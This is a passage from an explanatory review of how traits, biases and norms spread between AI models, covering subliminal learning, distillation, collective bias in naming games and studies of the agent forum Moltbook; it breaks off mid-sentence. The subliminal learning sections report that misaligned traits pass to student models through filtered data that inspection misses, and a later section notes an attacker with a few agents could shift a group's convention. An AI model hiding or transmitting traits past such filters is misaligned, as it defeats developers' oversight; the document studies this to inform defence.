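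Experiments on collapse often replace all the human text with machine text, which is an extreme case. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) makes this objection and reports that collapse did not occur when each new model trained on the original data plus the output of every earlier generation. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the data accumulate.

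That limit applies to random errors, not to errors that always lean the same way. The table shows what would happen if each model leaned one percentage point further than its training data and each generation wrote as much text as the original collection contained.

| Training data for each new model | Added lean, 10th model | Added lean, 40th model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 10 points | 40 points |
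| The original text and all earlier models' text | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Half original text, half the previous model's text | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Accumulation slows the growth of the added lean but doesn't stop it, because the original text becomes a smaller share of the whole. Keeping that share fixed does stop the growth, at one point divided by the share. If human text made up 76% of the data, roughly what Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web in August 2026 implies, the added lean would stop at 1.3 points. But the human share is falling, and keeping the original text also preserves its biases.

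### Subliminal learning

Training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model is called distillation, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their models. They can filter the teacher's outputs first to remove unwanted material. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can still pass from teacher to student after filtering, because data unrelated to the trait can transmit it. *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

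In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except plain lists in a fixed format. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, preferred owls more strongly after fine-tuning on these lists. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone was not enough to produce the preference.

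Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Students trained on numbers written by a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, although a filter had kept only correct and harmless ones.

Cloud and colleagues looked by hand and with language models for hints that the filters might have missed, but neither method reliably detected the traits. They also ran a control, which Tang, Anand and Paulo describe in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), that shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers. Most of the effect disappeared, although the students saw the same numbers overall. In that model, the signal seems to have been in how the numbers followed one another or fitted the prompts.

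A theorem helps to explain how numbers can carry a preference. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then change by *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, its weights change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

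Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. If the teacher's outputs on those data have changed at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction.

For example, a model might have two weights that both start at zero. Its number output is three times the first weight plus the second, and its fondness for owls is the sum of the two. Making the teacher fond of owls raises the first weight by 1 and the second by 2, so its fondness is 3 and its number output is 5. A student trained only to match the output of 5 ends with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a fondness of 2. A different model might produce numbers in the same way but have a fondness equal to the first weight minus three times the second. The same training would leave its fondness at zero.

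The theorem guarantees a direction for a small step but gives little indication of how far a real student will move. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside larger models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal mostly acted like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Training gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not shift a model's answers directly did not pass to students either, so not every trait can be transmitted this way.

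A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a preference similar, but not identical, to the teacher's. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss this.

### Can hidden traits pass between model families?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur when teacher and student had different base models. A Qwen2.5 student trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not acquire the teacher's preference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier version.

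Later studies have found transfer between model families, though it is usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning (2026)* trained two students on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen2.5 model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

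Tang and colleagues tested more systematically whether transfer requires shared starting weights, mostly on small models with 160 million parameters. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparable control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% were affected, far more than chance would produce, but the median gain was only 2.5 points. Shared starting weights therefore make transfer much easier but are not necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that they are sufficient for a small step.

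The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language, so these results may overstate the practical risk. But transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different families. Companies can easily use this method with their own models, but an outsider who sees only another company's answers usually can't.

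Abilities may be harder to pass on than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A Nemotron student trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

Traits seem to pass between model families more readily through natural language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two studies that suggest this, one of which found transfer across several families through filtered text. Ordinary prose can convey attitudes that any model can learn, and these may remain after explicit mentions are filtered out.

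### Distillation between companies

Models from different companies usually have different starting weights, so hidden signals in numbers generated by one model would probably transmit little to another. Values can pass much more directly through a teacher model's answers, which often express them openly.

Some distillation between makers is public knowledge. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write the 52,000 instructions and answers in Alpaca, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama on them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model.

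There is also experimental evidence that political stances can spread this way. *Value Drifts* fine-tuned a Llama 3 model, made by Meta, on Alpaca and on WildChat, whose answers come from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In both cases, the model took on stances on immigration from text written by another company's models. The experiment doesn't show how much of this influence would survive in a commercial product, which goes through much more training on other data.

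Claims about secret distillation are harder to assess. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs without permission, but it did not publish that evidence at the time. DeepSeek's V3 model also sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because a developer could unintentionally collect some of the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. Even proof of copying would not show that values had passed from one model to the other. To show that, researchers would need to compare the student with an otherwise identical model trained without the teacher's answers, and outsiders rarely have access to one.

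## Conventions and collective bias in groups of AI agents

AI agents that work together influence one another, unlike models in a transmission chain, where each model influences only the next. Such agents can settle on conventions that nobody gave them. They can also develop a collective bias, which is a bias in the group's choices that goes beyond the individual biases of its members. Much of the evidence comes from a simple coordination game in which researchers can follow every choice.

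### The naming game

The naming game models how a group without a leader comes to share a name for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. It repeats four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, such as ten letters, without knowing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
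3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds both choices and the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five meetings and appears in its next prompt.

The prompt tells each agent to earn as many points as it can. It doesn't mention a group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek wider agreement.

Suppose four agents choose between the names Q and M and behave like Llama 3.1, whose probabilities Ashery and colleagues measured. An agent with an empty memory chooses M 51% of the time. After a match, an agent almost always keeps the name it chose, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. By chance, agent 1 starts with Q and the other three with M. Agent 1 first meets agent 2, and agent 3 meets agent 4. Then agent 1 meets agent 3, and agent 2 meets agent 4.

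| Agent | First meeting | Second meeting | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chose Q, saw M | chose M, saw M | 100% |
| 2 | chose M, saw Q | chose Q, saw M | 85% |
| 3 | chose M, saw M | chose M, saw M | 99.9% |
| 4 | chose M, saw M | chose M, saw Q | 16% |

So far, M's lead has not grown. Agents 1 and 2 swapped names after their mismatch, and agent 4 has now probably picked up Q from agent 2. If agents remembered only their last meeting, Q could circulate like this indefinitely. With a longer memory, one mismatch has less effect on an agent that also remembers several matches.

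Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 24 agents chooses whichever name most of its last five partners chose. If 14 agents happen to start with M, its share is 58%. A lead at least that large, for one name or the other, occurs by luck more than half the time. The chance that at least three of five random partners chose M is then about 65%, which becomes M's new share after each agent has had five more partners. Repeating the calculation gives shares of 77%, 92% and over 99%, and Q would have won in the same way if 14 agents had started with it.

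### Which name wins?

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten letters, using Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. The groups agreed on a letter by about round 15, except the Llama 2 groups, which ran on the oldest model and took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

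Some letters won much more often than others, although each should win about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. The preferences of single agents explain part of this difference. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, which single agents already strongly preferred. But groups of Claude and Llama 2 agents also favoured certain letters in the ten-letter game, which left out A, even though single agents with empty memories showed no significant preference.

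The comparison is clearer in a version with only Q and M. The table also shows how many agents it took to overturn an established convention. The counts come from the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
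| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

A lean towards M in single agents that is too small for the test to detect could in principle grow into a large one. That can't explain the result for Llama 3, whose single agents chose M slightly less than half the time. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

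The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed to match twice, once with each name, follows its latest partner 85% of the time if that partner chose M, but only 45% of the time if that partner chose Q. Testing agents with empty memories doesn't reveal this difference. By the third meeting, agents choose M 56% of the time on average, and each new M in an agent's memory makes the next more likely.

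The effect doesn't require post-training. The researchers had the base version of Llama 3.1 choose between two random strings of letters and numbers. Its average probability of choosing one of the strings rose from 51% at first to 63% by the second meeting.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement and adding committed agents, which chose the other name whatever their partners did. With too few committed agents, the group ended up with a mixture of names. Above a certain number, which researchers call the critical mass, every agent switched to the other name.

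The name that groups tended to choose on their own was also harder to overturn. One committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, while the reverse took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude groups, which had the weakest preference between the names, needed five committed agents in either direction. Overturning M in a Llama 2 group took a majority of the group, 16 of 24 agents.

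For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 25% of a group of people could change a convention. The figures for models are less precise than they look, because the Llama 3 test used only three runs and a memory of three meetings, and the other tests counted a change only if it happened within 30 rounds. Still, the differences are large enough to matter for security, because an attacker who controls a few agents might change one convention easily but hardly affect another.

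### Amplified, created and reversed

Letters have little to do with human prejudice, so the same researchers and a fourth colleague repeated the game with eleven pairs of words, many of them social categories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen model QwQ-32B. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then ran simulations from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched games with live models and made it practical to study much larger groups.

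In groups of 24, they found three patterns:

- **Amplified:** Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Created:** Single agents from the same two models were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups usually settled on "gay".

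The standard theory of the naming game assumes that each agent has a fixed bias that doesn't depend on its memory, and it predicts only the first pattern.

Between "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. But Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his". Testing only the agents' first choices would not have predicted this difference.

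### Why large groups become predictable

Flint and colleagues also varied group size. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially always with 1,000. Two agents were enough to make the result certain for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White".

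As with random drift, chance in the first few choices can decide which word a small group adopts, while in a large group even a slight bias towards one word is usually enough for the group to adopt it.

For very large groups, the researchers ignored chance and tracked only averages, which physicists call a mean-field theory. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

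d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term subtracts agents whose memory changes from *k*, and the second adds those whose memory becomes *k*. The group stops changing when the two terms cancel for every memory. This usually happens only when everyone uses the same word, so there are two possible end points, one for each word.

An end point is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents use the other word. For most models and pairs, either both end points were stable or only the favoured word's end point was. When both are stable, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting positions from which the group moves towards it. The majority-of-five rule gives the two names equal basins, with the boundary at 50%.

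A small change to that rule can produce a reversal. Suppose that agents choose M if at least two of their last five partners did, but that 60% of agents with empty memories choose Q. The boundary is now at about 13%, and M starts well above it at 40%. M's share rises to 66%, then 95%, then almost 100%, although most agents started with Q. If all agents happened to start with Q, they would stay with it. The chance of that is 22% in a group of three, but only about 1 in 200,000 in a group of 24. This is consistent with Flint and colleagues' finding that Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more.

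A few groups never settled on one word. In large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so the groups kept using both.

### What a test of one agent can miss

Developers may learn little about what a group will do by asking a single agent for its first choice, and even testing one group may mislead them if the real group is larger. Flint and colleagues therefore recommend studying the effects of group size. Quadir, in a 2026 summary for City St George's, University of London, makes the stronger claim that no amount of testing single agents will reveal what the group does.

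That goes too far for this game, because the researchers could predict the group by simulating it from the choices of single agents. With two names and five remembered meetings, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so they could use the model's response to each. This becomes impractical with ten names, when a full memory can take ten billion forms (100⁵), and in open-ended communities, where agents write whatever they like, nobody could list every possible history. Developers would then have to test actual groups, or at least test single agents on the histories they are most likely to encounter.

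### Do the models just recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be repeating material about coordination games from their training data. The researchers showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. If the agents are repeating training data, their agreement in the experiment isn't evidence that models form conventions in the way people do.

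*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that, from each model's perspective, there was only one partner. Agents that stuck to the first name that worked would have made agreement across the group harder, since different pairs succeed with different names. Knowledge of the game also doesn't indicate which name should win, and it can't easily explain why a committed minority could overturn a settled convention.

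The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that conventions arise spontaneously than against the findings on collective bias. Whether agents learned to coordinate from game theory textbooks may not matter much for predicting what a group of them will do. Barrie and Törnberg note a similar effect in people, with economics students more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts.

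### Is a word chosen for points a norm or a prejudice?

An agent that chooses "his" to earn points has not expressed a view about men or women, because the words in the game don't refer to anyone. Flint and colleagues accept this, and use "misalignment" only for a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what their group settles on. They don't say which outcomes would be desirable. Their experiments show that interaction can change a preference for a word, but not that it changes how agents treat people.

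Whether the result counts as a norm is also debatable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that don't depend on how agents think. Members of the group must behave alike, they must keep the behaviour going by rewarding or punishing one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviours. A large group that always reaches the same word fails the last test, even if the other word would be stable once everyone used it. Small groups, which can settle on either word, come closer to having a convention. The paper also objects that researchers often tell agents what to care about, such as points, so those experiments can't show what the models would care about without being told.

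However, agents don't seem to need rewards to agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed them, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still moved from an even start towards one of three labels.

Another study replaced labels with opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions and no reward. At each step, one agent saw which position every other agent supported and then chose its own. The chance of choosing the first position closely followed

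*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where *m* is that position's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own lean. Suppose that β is 2 and only 5% of agents support the position they lean towards, so *m* is −0.9. With a weak lean of 0.1, an agent has a 4% chance of choosing that position, and the group stays stuck. With a lean of 0.5 the chance is 17%, and as the group changes it rises to 34%, 68% and 97%.

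In groups of Gemma 3 agents, whether the starting split affected the outcome depended on the options. Groups that started evenly split moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, almost all runs stayed there. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point tested.

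Temporary pressure could also have a lasting effect. Adding 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50 reversed the group's view on the gender question, and the group kept the new view after the researchers removed the added agents. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned because they differ from the position a group reaches from an even start, but that difference doesn't show that either position is right.

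These results show that the effects are not limited to meaningless words and points. However, they cover only one-line declarations of support, which may not predict what an agent does when it has a task to complete.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version closer to conversation, in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered their partners' reasons. Neutral agents still developed a collective bias, which again grew with group size. The researchers have not established whether groups can also reverse a preference in this version.

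### Groups that mix different models

Each group described so far ran on copies of a single model, which share the same leanings. Real systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4. Each group had 24 agents, usually eight from each of three models. Each model had its own label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja", and the researchers filled each agent's memory with 20 copies of its model's label. In each interaction, one agent chose a label and another added it to its memory, and neither earned points.

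In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its games, compared with the third expected by chance. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the shares of wins were much closer, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how strongly models follow the majority in their own memory. If 60% of an agent's memory is one label, a weak model might choose that label about 60% of the time, while a stronger one chooses it more often. The stronger model therefore keeps using its original label longer, and the others gradually adopt it.

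Mixing models thus doesn't guarantee that their biases cancel out. If the result extends to values, a group with one strong model and many weaker ones could end up with the strong model's bias. The experiment gave each model an arbitrary label, though, so it doesn't show what happens when the weaker models have firm preferences.

### Cooperation over generations

In the naming game, a match benefits both agents immediately. Many human norms are harder to sustain because people have to give something up to follow them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) studied one such norm, generosity towards people who have been generous to others.

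Twelve agents played a donor game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one could give some of its resource to the other, who received twice that amount. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the pair's total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor is left with 5. The donor benefits from giving only if other agents later reward it. To make this possible, donors could see how much their partner had given the last time it was a donor, and how the recipient of that gift had behaved before that.

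After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents survived and six new ones joined. The new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so strategies were both selected and passed on. The process ran for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

Cooperation grew over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, declined among GPT-4o agents, and showed no overall trend among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. In the best run for each model, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. The surviving agents were increasingly generous in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. In GPT-4o groups, agents that gave little could apparently benefit from others' gifts without losing future ones.

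Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend resources to punish others. Groups of Claude agents used this option to cooperate even more, while the other two models gained nothing from it. A rule that supports cooperation in one model's groups may therefore fail in another's.

The models date from 2024, and five runs per model are too few for a reliable average. Claude agents were also more generous from the first generation, so selection started from a higher level of cooperation. Even so, results differed substantially between Claude runs, which suggests that small early differences can determine whether a norm of generosity takes hold.

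## Conformity: whether AI agents take on the norms of their community

Agents in a coordination game can agree on a name within a few rounds, but their agreement doesn't show that the group has changed them. Suppose all the agents in an online philosophy community end their posts with a question. They may share a model that writes this way everywhere, or they may be imitating the posts they have just read and would stop if they read something else. They have taken on the community's norm only if the community has changed them so that they keep the habit after they leave.

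An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would make many copies of one agent, randomly assign half to the philosophy community and half to a community with different habits, and later test all of them somewhere else. The table shows when the two halves should differ.

| Why agents in a community are alike | In their communities | Elsewhere, with saved notes | Elsewhere, without notes |
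|---|---|---|---|
| They share a model | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| They adjust to the conversation | different | no difference | no difference |
| They keep notes that carry the habit | different | different | no difference |
| Developers retrained them on the community's posts | different | different | different |

Adjusting to a conversation can have serious effects even if the change doesn't last. *Got a Secret?* (2026), which tests whether agents protect private information, describes how agents later in a discussion added family and personal details that nobody had asked for. It concludes that exposure to a community's norms is enough to influence agents, whether or not the agents internalise those norms.

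### Three studies of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Meta bought it in March (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a text file. The agent activates at regular intervals, fetches a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, for example by reading new posts and commenting on some of them.

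Three studies drew different conclusions from overlapping data. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) concluded that agents respond to rewards, converge on local norms and enforce them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no robust socialisation, which it defines as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond what would have happened anyway. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) concluded that Moltbook has all the features of a social network but almost none of the social behaviour.

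| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from launch until | 28 February | 8 February | 9 March |
| Posts | 1.04 million | 0.29 million | 1.31 million |
| Comments | 3.2 million | 1.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Main evidence | recurring kinds of post, complaints, behaviour before and after a popular post | changes in posts, compared with chance | replies, votes, topics, effects of new instructions |

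### Do upvotes change what agents write?

Feng and colleagues compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona description, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers attribute this drop to the upvotes. But similarity to the persona also fell over agents' first week in general, so the before-and-after comparison can't show that upvotes were the cause. The most popular agents did write about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for moderately popular agents.

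Li and colleagues included a control for chance. They split each agent's posts into consecutive batches, of ten for example, and picked out the most and least upvoted 30% of each batch. They then measured

net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts,

where distance is one minus the cosine between the vectors that represent the posts. If an agent's next batch is 0.02 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones, its net progress is 0.07. An agent that learns from its readers should score above zero. The real scores centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers had shuffled the upvotes at random. Commenting on a post had no clear effect either. Agents' later posts came no closer to the post they had commented on than to random posts from the same day.

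The two results are compatible, because an agent can drift from its persona without moving towards what its readers liked. The dates also matter, because on 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents published 356,389 automated commands for trading a token, 96% of that day's posts. An agent that joined in would seem to have abandoned its persona, regardless of the votes it had received.

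The comparison with shuffled votes is the better evidence on whether agents learn anything from upvotes. But it covers only agents that posted often, and it measures topics and word patterns. An agent could learn to admit its mistakes, for example, without changing either very much.

### Local norms and their enforcement

To find norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did. However, a recurring pattern is a norm only if members expect it of one another, and some of these patterns were just the trading commands.

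Complaints are better evidence of expectations. In communities unrelated to trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood of commands, and 305 of them complained about it. But complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the flood without having received any of it. Feng and colleagues interpret this as enforcement across community boundaries. A shared model would explain it equally well, since language models are trained on many human complaints about spam and may object to it anywhere.

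Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce norms, but they looked mainly at votes, and there were only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The 305 complaints found among a million posts are real, but so rare that they conflict with this result less than they seem to.

The studies also differ on what makes a community distinctive. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for a shared subject and rarely found one. Of 863 communities, 92.5% covered nearly every topic, and the one called "travel" contained nothing about travel. Such communities can still have a usual post format, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues measured.

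### Instructions, personalities and models

Much of the uniformity on Moltbook comes from the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. More than 91% of authors never returned to the discussion under their own post, and until March the checklist didn't include this step. Agents also ignored general advice to upvote good posts. After upvoting was added to the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days of data available.

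Some habits persisted through all six changes, including an agreeable tone and nearly identical self-descriptions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the models.

Wilson and colleagues put 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, varying either the personality file, the model, or the rules about memory and independence. The agents did not end up writing alike. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across different personalities, and from 92 to 216 words across different models with the default personality.

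The effect of memory was unclear. Of the two agents told to check each action first, the one without memory posted in 11 communities and the one with memory posted in 4. Of the two free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory posted in 5 and the one with memory posted in 8. Each condition had only one agent, so either difference could be chance. The experiment also measured style rather than values, and did not test the agents away from Moltbook.

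### How much of it came from people?

Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion about crustaceans and declared hostility towards humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of this. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, but the intervals will become less regular if its owner also tells it to post. Li measures this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give 1.44.

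Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six themes that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, agents' talk of "my human", repeated a phrase from Moltbook's instructions.

The percentages are less reliable than the tracing of particular themes. Moltbook changed its recommended posting interval from about four hours to 30 minutes during the period Li studied. A fully automatic agent that posted every four hours for one week and every half hour for the next would score about 1.2 for irregular timing, and so count as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat irregular timing as a sign of automation when it comes in rapid bursts. They found this pattern in 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting at the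 end of their study.

Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that attentive owners reconnected their agents first. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents not needing reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation.

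The number of people involved is also uncertain. Leaked data showed about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every owner had just one agent, but they counted only the roughly 107,000 profiles linked to an account on X.

Human involvement could make conformity look stronger or weaker than it is in the other studies. Owners who give their agents similar orders can create what looks like a local norm. An owner's orders can also hide conformity by overriding what the agent has picked up from other posts. Moltbook therefore provides good evidence that thousands of agents can interact without visibly shaping one another, but it is a poor test of whether agents are capable of shaping one another.

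### Values that agents never expressed

In a simulation, agents have no owners, and researchers know what values each agent is supposed to have. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used about 1,200 personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The personas held about 3,900 conversations in pairs, on 15 topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the program saved a summary, including any change in the agent's views, for the agent to read before the next one.

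Another language model judged which values the agents expressed. The researchers compared the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations with its assigned values, and then with those it expressed over its whole history of about six conversations.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at first | Drifted later | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) | Moderate on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) |
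|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and between 2% and 7% drifted later. Under a looser standard that also accepted a balanced position, 52.5% of GPT-4o's personas expressed their values from the start, but fewer than half did for each of the other two models.

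The final population was still badly distorted. Moderates became scarcer, while traditional and survival-oriented personas became more common, as did several combinations that are rare in the survey. Drift can't explain most of this. With Gemma, the traditional and survival-oriented share grew by 29 percentage points, although only 6.4% of personas drifted. Most of the distortion must have been there from the first conversations, because the models had mostly failed to play their assigned roles. Someone who saw only the final population could wrongly conclude that the agents had persuaded one another.

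This shifts the concern from drift to the models' defaults. Preventing agents from influencing one another would do little to fix a simulated society if the agents misrepresent people before they have talked much. Instructions can make the problem worse. Personas told to be persuasive had about three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values, depending on the model. In a smaller test of 82 personas, leaving out details such as age, country and religion raised GPT-4o's success rate to 71%, but Gemma's only to 39%. Part of that improvement may come from the sample, which gave every combination of values equal weight and so included fewer moderates.

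The drift figures are probably too low, because each persona's whole history includes the two conversations it is compared with. The move towards survival values may also partly reflect the topics. People who discuss unemployment benefits or fair prices for crops will talk about economic security whatever their values are, and the judge could mistake this for a survival orientation.

### Does overwork change an agent's politics?

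Agents can also change in response to how others treat them. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an experiment from February 2026, tested this in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. They varied four conditions independently:

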